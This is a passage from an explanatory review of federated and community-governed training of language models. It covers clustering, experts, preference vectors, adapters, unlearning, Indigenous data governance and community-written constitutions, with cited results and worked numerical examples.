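| English sources | 75 million | 73.8 | 107.3 | 40.7 | 85.8 |
| English sources | 125 million | 48.3 | 53.9 | 24.8 | 29.6 |
| Evenly mixed English | 75 million | 167.3 | 145.3 | not reported | 67.0 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 1.91 times comes from the first row, where WorldLM's perplexity was little more than half that of a standard federation. Participants who trained alone did much better still, so the abstract is generous in saying that WorldLM "approaches" local models. Iacob and colleagues expect the local models to perform poorly on unfamiliar text, and perplexity did rise late in training on the small Bulgarian and Ukrainian datasets. These concerns are reasonable, but for a community that mainly wants a model of its own language, the results favour training alone.

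WorldLM also depended on grouping similar texts together. When the researchers swapped Wikipedia with the medical abstracts, so that each group held dissimilar texts, perplexity rose from 73.8 to 140.1, worse than the standard federation's. The local layers did reduce the harm from noise added for privacy. Adding noise to two participants' updates raised WorldLM's perplexity to about 102, while the standard federation's rose to about 725.

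### Experts trained separately

Data owners can also train their parts of a model at different times, without exchanging updates in rounds. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built FLEXOLMO, a mixture-of-experts model, this way. Such a model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and combines the outputs of the highest-scoring few.

1. Every owner receives the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and has learned from a trillion tokens of web text.
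2. The owner sets up two experts, both copied from the public model. One stays frozen, and the other trains on the owner's data.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that helps the router recognise text like its own.
4. The organiser puts all the experts and lists together. It may then tune the router on public text that resembles the owners' data.

The frozen expert allows the separately trained experts to work together. Without it, a version with four experts averaged 38.8 on a set of benchmarks, barely above the public model's 36.9, while the full method reached 47.8. A model trained on the combined data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

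The largest version combined the public model with experts on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier merging method. Shi and colleagues report a 41% gain over the public model, but these averages show a gain of only 24%. About half of the increase came from mathematics and code, which the public model could barely do.

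This design suits differences in subject better than differences in values. The router chooses experts based on the text, so if people in A and B ask about the family in the same words, it chooses the same experts for both. An operator would have to turn on B's expert only for B's users, which is technically easy because operators can add or remove experts without retraining. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks, so a community with a right to withdraw could remove its data's influence by withdrawing its expert.

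The main obstacle is the amount of text needed. Each owner trained on 50 billion tokens, very roughly 37 billion words. A thousand people each writing a thousand words a day would need about a century to produce that much, although an owner can reuse its text, as the mathematics expert's owner did three times. Sharing an expert also exposes some of its training data. In an extraction test, Shi and colleagues recovered 1.6% of sampled documents from the mathematics expert alone and 0.7% from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on them. They recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

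### Clusters of similar clients

A federation can instead train one full model for each group of similar clients. In a common method, similar to FedBiscuit's grouping, each client joins the group whose model best fits its data, and the coordinator averages updates only within each group. With two groups, A's clients would train one model towards 0.9 and B's would train the other towards 0.2.

The number of clusters determines which differences between clients are preserved. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 clients who differed in whether they liked simple or advanced explanations and whether they liked humour. With four clusters, the method recovered all four combinations. With two, it separated clients by level of explanation but mixed those who liked humour with those who didn't. A coordinator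 who chose two clusters to save computing would also have decided which difference to preserve, perhaps without knowing it.

#### Opposite preferences and a shared starting point

Kim and colleagues' results from August 2026 suggest that clients with opposite preferences can share a starting point, whereas clustering assumes they need separate models. The team trained reward models on the simulated clients, with four groups of ten, and then let each client train its copy further on its own comparisons.

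| Starting model | Accuracy before local training | After ten local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| A separate model for each true group | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| One model from federated averaging | 50.4% | 93.5% |

The federated model began no better than guessing and ended slightly ahead of the models trained for each group. Kim and colleagues explain that every client has to detect how two replies differ, and that clients disagree only about which reply is better. Averaging strengthens the shared ability to detect the difference, while the opposite preferences cancel out. The resulting model has weak preferences that a few local training steps can change. The pooled model had much stronger preferences, and about half of them were wrong for any given client.

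The cancellation works best when the groups are equal. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, the federated model had an accuracy of 62% after 200 rounds, and ten local steps did not improve it. Drawing clients evenly from the groups raised accuracy after local training to 92%. The full method, FedGD, finds the groups by clustering, then samples evenly from them. Training for 400 rounds also raised ordinary federated averaging to 91%, so the imbalance mostly slowed training.

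Equal weighting could help A and B in the same way. The equally weighted 0.55 was little use to B as a final answer, but it is a much better starting point than 0.76, because B's log-odds have to move by 1.59 from there instead of 2.54. A's log-odds have to move further, by 2.00 instead of 1.04, but A also has four times as many answers to learn from.

Results with real people were less dramatic. For 34 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy after local training was 64.4% with FedGD, 63.0% with ordinary federated averaging, 61.0% with pooled training and 54.6% when each annotator trained alone. FedGD's lead over federated averaging was 24 of the 1,700 test comparisons in a single run, which is too little to show that balancing helped. The gain over training alone is more convincing, although it shrank from about ten points to five with a larger base model. These annotators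 also came from the consensus-seeking project used to test FedBiscuit, so the results are weak evidence about deep conflicts of value.

### A preference vector for each client

The local part can be as small as a list of 32 numbers. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) infer such a list, called a vector, from each client's comparisons. Clients jointly train a selector that uses the vector to choose between replies. The coordinator then uses the selector to train one chatbot that also receives the vector, so it can answer different clients differently.

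When each client has few comparisons, the vectors tend to become almost identical and carry no information. In May 2026, Koo and colleagues published two ways to counter this. Each client uses other clients' vectors as a guide to its own, giving more weight to similar clients. The coordinator also sorts the vectors into groups, and training pulls each group towards a different point.

In the tests, half of the clients held only comparisons about helpfulness and half only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o judged how often each chatbot's replies beat those of a fixed baseline. With Gemma 2B, the win rates were:

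| Method | Helpfulness, 10 clients | Harmlessness, 10 clients | Helpfulness, 100 clients | Harmlessness, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO | 52.3% | 83.1% | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| FedBiscuit | 51.7% | 82.5% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| Preference vectors | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

The advantage persisted when only two of ten clients belonged to one group. It also extended to clients who had not taken part in training. After the system inferred their vectors, these clients had win rates of 63.2% for helpfulness and 91.2% for harmlessness, close to the 65.3% and 94.3% for clients who had taken part.

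These gains are large, but most people want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, so the test is a mild version of the conflict between A and B. The published formula for the selector is also puzzling because it adds an adjustment that depends on the vector but not directly on the two replies. A fixed vector could therefore favour whichever reply comes first, but not a particular kind of reply. The personalisation may come from inferring a new vector for each comparison, which would make it less clear what a client's average vector represents.

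The vectors also raise a privacy problem. The coordinator receives each participating client's vector in every round and passes it on to other clients. Secure aggregation would hide the individual vectors, but the coordinator needs them to form the groups. A community worried about revealing its religious or political leanings might object more to sending this short profile than an ordinary update.

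### Private adapters trained by federated DPO

In most federated work with adapters, clients share the adapter and keep the base model fixed. In Jiang and Sarkar's October 2026 paper, clients instead train the base model together by DPO, and each also trains a LoRA adapter that never leaves its machine. They reason that an averaged adapter would mix general improvements with incompatible personal preferences. However, clients must upload changes to the whole base model, so the method loses the usual saving in communication.

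They tested the method on a language model of 82 million parameters, with five clients that each held 120 comparisons. On comparisons of Reddit comments, accuracy was about 80% with private adapters and 82% with ordinary federated DPO. On comparisons of chatbot replies, it was about 95% with private adapters and 92% with ordinary federated DPO. However, elsewhere the paper gives the average with private adapters as 90–92%, which would remove the advantage.

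Neither result shows whether adapters capture a client's values. Jiang and Sarkar divided the comparisons among clients at random, so clients had no systematic differences for the adapters to learn, and they measured accuracy on the same comparisons they had used for training. They acknowledge both limitations. The clearest benefit was that the shared model trained more smoothly, ending with a smaller gradient on both datasets.

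### What a local part costs

#### Little data for each group

Dividing a model among groups also leaves less data for training each group's part. If B had only 20 answers to the question about the family, its estimated yes-rate for that question alone would have a standard error of about nine percentage points.

A good shared starting point reduces this problem. Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, group clients by which of their goals the model currently serves worst, train a starting model for each group, and then adapt it with 20 examples from each client. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset, the average score was 0.83, compared with 0.76 when all clients started from one federated model and 0.72 with no training. In a separate test, their way of grouping clients was only slightly better than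 grouping them by stated preferences, scoring 0.72 against 0.70.

In these experiments, a client's preferences were weights on goals such as helpfulness, safety and honesty, and a reward model did the scoring. Twenty examples may be enough to choose a balance between goals a model has already learned, but they are much less likely to teach it a value its developers never represented.

#### Who belongs where

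Someone has to decide which local part each person gets. A nurse who grew up in B and works in a hospital in A could reasonably want either model, or want B's for her family and A's for her patients. Clustering by behaviour avoids asking her, but it may put her in a group she doesn't identify with. Letting her choose is more respectful, though her choice reveals something about her. She can also choose only among the groups that somebody has set up.

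#### Stereotyping

A model fitted to B gives yes a probability of 20%. If it always gives its most likely answer, it answers no for everyone in B, including the fifth who would want their family present. This still matches more people than the shared model, which always answered yes and so suited only that fifth. But people may find an error harder to notice or challenge when it is made in the name of their own community. Personal adapters avoid this by learning from one person's judgements, but they have even less data to learn from. Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can also create "filter bubbles" and reinforce harmful biases.

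Harmful preferences are harder to detect in a private adapter. Jiang and Sarkar suggest monitoring or auditing adapters, but this would reduce the privacy that was a reason for keeping them local.

#### Less influence on everyone else's model

Keeping part of the model local can weaken a community's influence on the shared part. Suppose B trains a private adapter together with the shared model, and A has no adapter. Once the adapter has brought B's answer to 20%, B's gradient is zero, so B stops changing the shared model. A then moves the shared answer from 76% to 90%. B's members get the answer they want when they use their adapter, but anyone who uses the shared model without it gets an answer that reflects only A.

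Jiang and Sarkar present this effect as an advantage, because disagreements that an adapter can capture stay out of the shared model and no longer disturb its training. That is true if the only aim is to serve each client well. A community that also wants outsiders' chatbots to reflect its views should prefer a method such as Ditto, where clients still train the shared model on all their data. The shared answer stays at 76%, so B keeps its 20% share of the compromise.

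### Fine-tuning alone or adding a community model

A community that has its own data, a suitable open model and some computing power may not need a federation. It can fine-tune the model itself, choose its own objective and send no updates to anyone. PLURAL's country models, which needed survey answers from only 100 people per country, suggest that local fine-tuning can shift a model's values noticeably, though not very far.

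A community that trains a model alone loses the benefit of others' data, which was worth five to ten percentage points to the Reddit annotators. Heavy training on narrow data can also damage a model's other abilities. When Shi and colleagues trained the public model further on news alone, its average score fell from 42.4 to 32.5, although it became slightly better at writing news. Adapters change far fewer parameters, so a community could limit this damage by training one on top of a fixed model.

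*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) offers another option, in which small community models work alongside a large one at run time. When someone in B asks about the family, the large model could use the output of a small model trained on B's writing or judgements before it replies. The paper describes ways of combining the models for each of the three kinds of pluralism: presenting the range of reasonable views, answering from one perspective, and matching the proportions of views in a population. It reports improvements on all three with six large models, which generally followed the community models' output.

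This approach works even when a company does not release its model's parameters, and a community that was left out can be added later without retraining the large model. For a small group, this is probably more practical than training an expert on 50 billion tokens or taking part in hundreds of rounds of averaging. However, the large model learns nothing from the community, and its operator still chooses which community models to connect and when to consult them.

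## Who decides what is trained, released and withdrawn

Every federated project involves decisions outside the averaging step, and these can matter more to a community than its weight in the average. Even if B won half the weight on the question about the family, the coordinator could test the model only on A's questions or refuse to release it.

### Eight decisions and who makes them

The table shows who usually makes eight of these decisions in three kinds of project. Community-run federations that train models are still mostly proposals, so the last column describes what a community would decide if it ran one.

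| Decision | Phone federation, such as Gboard | Hospital or business consortium | Community-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The company | The leading members or the coordinator | The community, from models that others have released |
| Task | The company | The members, by contract | The community |
| Permitted data | The company, though owners can opt out | Each member, within the contract's requirements | The community, under its own rules |
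| Aggregation rule | The company | The coordinator, following an agreed protocol | The community, or whoever supplies its software |
| Evaluation | The company | The members, case by case | The community, if it can pay for testing |
| Release | The company | The members, who usually all receive the model | The community |
| Later changes | The company | The coordinator, with each member's approval | The community, while it has staff and money |
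| Exit | Owners can stop contributing, but the company keeps the model | The contract sets the terms | The community sets the terms for its members |

Some of these decisions limit what later ones can achieve. A community that picks its own task and tests still starts with a model that its developers have trained to favour certain answers. The choice of task can also exclude values altogether, as it does in the cancer centres' model for predicting who would benefit from early radiation.

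Evaluation deserves more attention from communities than it usually gets. Whoever writes the tests decides which failures count, and a model that passes them all is likely to be released. A community with no say over training could still gain a good deal of influence if the coordinator agreed to let it write some of the tests and to withhold any model that failed them.

### Who keeps the trained model

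The word "federated" may make the method sound more democratic than it is. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, note that the word also describes social networks in which communities run their own servers and exchange posts through a common standard. Each community decides what its server hosts and which other servers it connects to. Federated learning distributes the computing work instead, and the organisation that convened the training usually keeps the model.

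The main example is Gboard as it worked when training took place on phones. Google has since moved to encrypted uploads, but this doesn't affect the argument because the company kept the model under both systems.

Perry and colleagues distinguish three layers at which artists and other creative communities can govern their work. Storage covers where the files are kept and who can access them. Circulation covers the terms on which the work is distributed, including credit, payment and the right to withdraw it. Learning covers who may train a model on the work, and who then holds, adapts and governs that model. Perry and colleagues find that artists' organisations have established control over storage and circulation but have little say over learning.

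The TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that artists formed when their gallery dissolved in 2023, has strong control over the first two layers. Each studio keeps its own archive, with copies at other studios in case of loss. Members vote every quarter on who looks after the collection, and the trust shares out a commission on sales each year. Members can withdraw work from the archive but have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model trained on it.

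The Choral Data Trust, a project of the Serpentine gallery in London, went further towards the learning layer. Fifteen British choirs helped build a dataset specifically for training AI. The project appointed a data steward, worked out rules with legal advisers and let outside partners train models for an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The choirs consented to the training but, according to Perry and colleagues, they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates or what happens to it after the exhibition closes.

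This example supports the distinction between consenting to training and governing a model, but it is weak evidence about federated learning. The outside partners trained on a dataset that the choirs built together, so the choirs would have had the same problem without federated averaging. Perry and colleagues could accept this, since their broader claim is that "federation is a protocol, not a politics". On that view, a federation can give a community more or less control, depending on who governs the data and the model.

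They also raise a practical difficulty that a better constitution would not solve. Someone has to run the servers, read the licences and maintain the model. If nobody pays for this work, it falls to members who can afford to do it unpaid, and they may end up making the decisions too.

### What policies and contracts can enforce

Clients have some enforceable powers over training. In Google's newer system, the published access policy and trusted hardware limit what can be learned from uploads as well as how they are stored, so the company cannot secretly train a different kind of model on the same uploads. The same system could in principle enforce a community's values. A policy might specify a program that tests each new model on questions the community has written and releases only models that pass.

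The policy that governs the uploads no longer applies once the model leaves the protected hardware. Google can then install the model, alter it, combine it with another or retire it. Phone owners also have no way to propose terms of their own, such as a requirement that the keyboard handle their dialect better.

Contracts between organisations can also bind members' conduct after training. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) found that every project its interviewees described ran under legal contracts. These covered the training protocol, what data each member had to supply, who could have the model and how they could use it, and the penalties for breaking the agreement. A hospital with such a contract has real power over the learning layer. Perry and colleagues' complaint that the convenor keeps the model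 therefore applies much more to phones than to consortia, where all the members usually receive it.

However, the parties to these contracts are organisations. If a hospital agrees that a shared model may be sold to insurers, its patients face the consequences without having signed anything. A contract also can't stop a member from sending false updates or keeping a forbidden copy of the model. It only gives the other members a legal remedy if they find out, and a village clinic might not be able to afford legal action against a large hospital group.

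### Inside the consortia

Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Four worked for client organisations, ten worked for providers of the software and support, and seven were researchers. Health care and finance were the main applications. Eleven interviewees worked on systems in production and ten on trials.

Every deployed system had a single trusted coordinator, usually a member that led the consortium, though a software provider sometimes shared the work. The coordinator handled contracts and admissions, and merged and monitored the models. Some clients preferred this arrangement. An interviewee in finance recalled that outside organisations "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients" and would deal only with the coordinator.

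In larger consortia, a smaller group makes the decisions. One interviewee from a health care platform called it the "inner circle", and described an outer circle of members who are happy to take part because they see the benefits. The inner circle usually consists of the organisations with the most technical skill or the largest investment. This is an understandable way to run a difficult project, since members who have never trained a model may have few opinions about how to merge one. But it gives the least say to the kind of client that people have in mind when they argue for local values. A community organisation would probably join the outer circle and might hear about the choice of starting model or test only after the inner circle had made it.

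Members with the least data, or the worst, often gain the most from a shared model, much as the smallest Brazilian hospital did. Larger members tend to see this as unfair. Consortia have responded by requiring roughly equal contributions and giving every member the final model, so they tend to form among organisations of similar size. This rule is simple and avoids arguments about what each dataset is worth, but it excludes the small organisations that would benefit most. One researcher expected that two big banks would have to form the first major federation in finance.

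Researchers have devised formulas for measuring and rewarding each client's contribution. Only one interviewee described using such a method in a real setting, and the team had run it separately from the clients' own network. Members preferred to negotiate instead. A community with a small amount of unusual data could do well in negotiation if the other members badly needed those data, but could lose out if they cared only about volume. The interviews suggest it is more likely to lose out, because members who raised differences between their datasets often meant differences in size.

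Kuo and colleagues also compared the interviews with the 200 most cited papers on cross-silo learning. The papers concentrate on communication overhead and differences between clients' data. The interviewees talked more about organisational problems, such as explaining the method to managers, satisfying several legal departments and agreeing on how to judge the result. One platform employee said projects there did not need technical protections such as differential privacy, because members relied on accreditation and governance.

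The sample is small, and people who sell or study federated learning outnumber clients by more than four to one. Only one person used the phrase "inner circle", though the description of a leading group is more general. Nobody in the sample represented patients or bank customers, so the study provides good evidence about how organisations share power with one another but little about how they share it with the people whose records they hold.

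### Indigenous data governance

Tribal nations have a stronger claim to local control than most communities, because they already have governments, laws and a recognised right to decide as a group. They also have good reason to want it. In the 1990s, the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave DNA samples to Arizona State University researchers for a diabetes study. Hult's *South Dakota tribes seek restoration of federal support* recounts that a tribal member attending the university learned in 2003 that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The tribe, which had not agreed to these uses, sued and eventually received $700,000.

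Keeping the samples on tribal land would have helped in that case only if the tribe had also controlled what visiting researchers could do with them. Migration research can contradict a people's own account of its origins, and it affects every member whether or not they gave blood. Medical research usually relies on individual consent, which gives the group no way to refuse.

Genomic datasets contain few Indigenous people, so medical models may work badly for them. Publishing more Indigenous data would help the models but would take decisions about the data away from the communities. In *Federated learning and Indigenous genomic data sovereignty*, Boscarino, Cartwright and colleagues (2022) proposed federated learning as a solution, writing that it "may facilitate" sharing that is secure and has the community's consent. Kimmich, in *Sovereign by Design*, similarly recommends keeping data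 in stores that communities run and using it to train models through federated learning. Both are proposals, and the institutions that have followed have so far built something different.

#### The laboratory and the repository

Keolu Fox and Krystal Tsosie, two of the founders of the Native BioData Consortium, co-wrote the 2022 proposal. The consortium has operated since 2018 on the Cheyenne River Sioux Reservation in South Dakota. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2025), it stores biological samples and data, runs a certified laboratory, teaches young people and advises tribal leaders. It works under tribal jurisdiction and has a board and a tribal community advisory board. The consortium is a working example of Indigenous control over storage and research, but it does not list federated training among its activities.

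The consortium and several universities then designed a larger project, the Tribal Data Repository, to hold health data from COVID-19 research. Each tribal nation could keep its own repository and connect it to the others. ASU News' *Professor creates 'a safe harbor' for Indigenous data* (2025) describes voting panels of tribal experts that review and approve access requests. In an interview republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the consortium's director, Joseph Yracheta, said scientists would work on the data inside a virtual container and have to follow each nation's laws.

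"Federated" here describes the links between repositories. A scientist could use such a system to count infections without training a model, and this might be its most useful function. Tsosie, who leads the project at Arizona State University, gives the example of a small tribe in North Dakota that needed more ambulances but had no local statistics for its grant application. Better statistics would have helped that tribe directly, but a share in a national model might not have.

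If a nation opened its container to model training, the voting panel could refuse a project on behalf of the whole community, or make access conditional on the model's purpose. Phone owners and most patients lack that power. But controlling access to the data would not automatically give the nation a say over the model. The contract would also have to settle who may hold the trained parameters, whether the nation can test them before release, and what happens if the researcher later wants to use them for something else. Without such clauses, the nation would be in much the same position as the choirs.

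#### A system without data

Hult reports that the project's teams connected servers in South Dakota and Wisconsin, built an interface for researchers and wrote 82 contract templates and related documents, but had not yet filled the system with data. "We took the money and built the box," Yracheta said, but the team had not reached the more important work of building relationships with the tribes.

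The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded the repository $9 million in December 2023. NIH's *Announcing the Launch of the RADx Tribal Data Repository* names Stanford University as the prime awardee and the Native BioData Consortium as project and research director. Yracheta told Hult that the team argued with NIH officials, both before and after the award, about who would own the data and control its use. NIH shortened the project by a year and then ended its funding in March 2025, as part of wider cuts to COVID-19 research. The consortium had spent about a third of its roughly $3 million share. Five tribes asked their member of Congress to help restore the money. NIH's *Tribal Advisory Committee THRO Update* lists the repository as terminated.

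Work on the idea has continued. The Collaboratory for Indigenous Data Governance's *Webinar* (2026) announced a September 2026 discussion in which the consortium's leaders would describe the repository, its contracts and software for monitoring how outsiders use the data. This keeps the designs available to other communities, but it doesn't show that a repository is running.

The tribes had the right to withhold their data throughout, but NIH had the power to end the project before they could decide whether to share any. A community that wants lasting control therefore needs both good rules and funding that no single outside funder can cut off. Securing that funding may be harder than writing the rules.

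### Leaving after the model has learned

A client can usually stop contributing at any time. Removing what the model has already learned from that client is much harder, because each client's updates also affect the updates other clients send later.

Suppose client A's data favour a value of 1 for some parameter, and client C's favour 3. The shared value starts at 0, the clients have equal weight, and local training moves each client's copy halfway to the value that client's data favour.

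| | A's update | C's update | Shared value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 1.0 |
| Round 2 | 0 | +1.0 | 1.5 |

C now leaves, and the coordinator deletes C's updates. A's updates add up to 0.5. But if A had trained without C, it would have reached 0.5 after the first round and 0.75 after the second. A sent no change in round 2 only because C had already helped move the shared value to 1. Deleting C's updates doesn't undo that effect, and a real model may go through thousands of rounds.

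#### Retraining and approximate removal

Retraining without the departing client, called exact unlearning, is certain to remove that client's influence. But it takes a lot of computation and requires the remaining clients to take part again, although some may have left or deleted their data. Privacy protections can make retraining harder. For example, Google's decryption keys expire, after which nobody can retrain on the original uploads, even to honour a request to remove someone's influence.

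Federated unlearning usually means finding a cheaper approximation. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) notes that exact removal is often computationally infeasible, and that researchers have widely adopted a weaker standard modelled on differential privacy. Let U be the model after unlearning and R a model retrained without the client. For every set S of possible models, the standard requires that

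Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and that the same holds with U and R exchanged. When ε and δ are small, someone who examines the model can hardly tell whether the coordinator retrained it or used the shortcut.

This standard is hard to meet when the coordinator has never held the data. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that the coordinator must use substitutes, such as old updates or estimates of a client's influence, which may miss part of that influence. With secure aggregation, the coordinator lacks even each client's old updates, because it saw only their sum. Hiding clients' contributions well may therefore make them harder to remove later.

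Recent methods for removing data from trained models do well in tests on small models. After *FedCARE* (2026) removed a client from a model that classifies photographs, the model's accuracy was 78.52%, compared with 78.63% after retraining. In a separate test that removed individual examples, an attack to detect whether the model had trained on them scored 50.38%, close to guessing. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) reports a method that is up to two or three times faster than retraining and comes with a formal guarantee. Its tests used images, handwriting and medical data.

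These results are encouraging for a hospital that wants to leave a federation that trains a small diagnostic model, but less useful to a community that has helped align a chatbot. Similar overall accuracy does not show that a model has lost a group's vocabulary or opinions, and a test for individual examples may miss knowledge that hundreds of examples share. If the original training took weeks, cutting the computation by half or two-thirds would also still leave a lot to do.

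A departing client also has to take the coordinator's word that the client's influence on the model has gone. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, argue that clients have no reliable way to check this and that a notification is not enough, and they propose a framework for verification. Goswami's method includes one such check, in which clients look for fingerprints in the model. But these checks cover only the copy that the coordinator shows, and every member of a consortium may hold another. Only a contract can require them all to delete or replace their copies.

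#### Planning for exit

Leaving a federation is easier if its designers plan for it. Several researchers interviewed by Kuo and colleagues wanted federations to guarantee an opt-out, and one suggestion was to merge the clients' models only once. In the example, if the coordinator stopped after round 1, it could delete C's update and get exactly 0.5, the value A would have reached alone, because neither client's update yet depended on the other's. Separate experts and private adapters also make leaving easier, since an operator can disconnect them.

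Strong differential privacy also helps individuals who later withdraw their data, because it leaves little of any one person's influence on the model to remove, but it does not do the same for a whole community.

Even complete removal of its data may not give a community what it wants. If B withdrew from the federation with A and the coordinator retrained the model, the shared answer on the family would move from 76% yes to 90%. B would no longer influence the model, but its members might still encounter it in hospitals and offices. Threatening to leave helps B mainly when the other participants need it enough to change the model to keep it.

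### Rules that communities write themselves

Communities can also shape a model by writing down how it should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI, tried this with several groups. CIP's *Community Models* describes three: Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy, Nigerian digital influencers, and the Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison sentences.

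Members proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Software grouped the members by their votes and kept only the principles with high support in every group. These principles formed the chatbot's constitution. Each time someone asked a question, the chatbot compared it with the constitution, drafted a reply, checked the draft against the principles and revised it.

This rule treats minorities very differently from an average. If A and B used it, a principle that the family should always be present would fail however many members A had, because most of B would oppose it. A principle that the doctor should ask the patient first might pass in both groups. The weakness is that the constitution may not cover the most contested questions, and the chatbot would then rely on what its developers had taught it.

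Written rules have practical advantages over training. Members can read them, argue about them and delete one they regret without unlearning. A small group can also write a rule that would be very hard to infer from ratings. People in the Second Life Project wanted the chatbot to prioritize advice from a lawyer over contact with a parole officer, because ordinary advice could put them at risk. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this.

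All three groups finished their constitutions and got a working chatbot, but their members rarely used it. CIP gives several reasons. People often agreed on abstract values, such as fairness, before they had identified anything existing chatbots did wrong. Most people use a chatbot alone, for their own tasks, and can usually get what they want by explaining it in the prompt. A community's chatbot had to be more useful than ChatGPT, and often it wasn't. CIP recommends side-by-side comparisons with ordinary chatbots as a next step, so it remains unclear how much the constitutions improved the answers.

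A federation could have the same problem if hundreds of people spend months rating replies for a community model that they then have no reason to use. CIP concludes that collective rules are better suited to systems that people can't adjust for themselves, such as a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's software for deciding which patients to see first. That seems right, and it also matches where consortia already exist.

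But the owner of such a system still has to accept the rules. CIP had earlier worked with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on a constitution drawn from the views of about 1,000 Americans. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the public's constitution overlapped little with its own, but adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models. Patients who write rules for a hospital's software would need the hospital to put those rules into its contract with the supplier, along with the right to test each new version before it is used.
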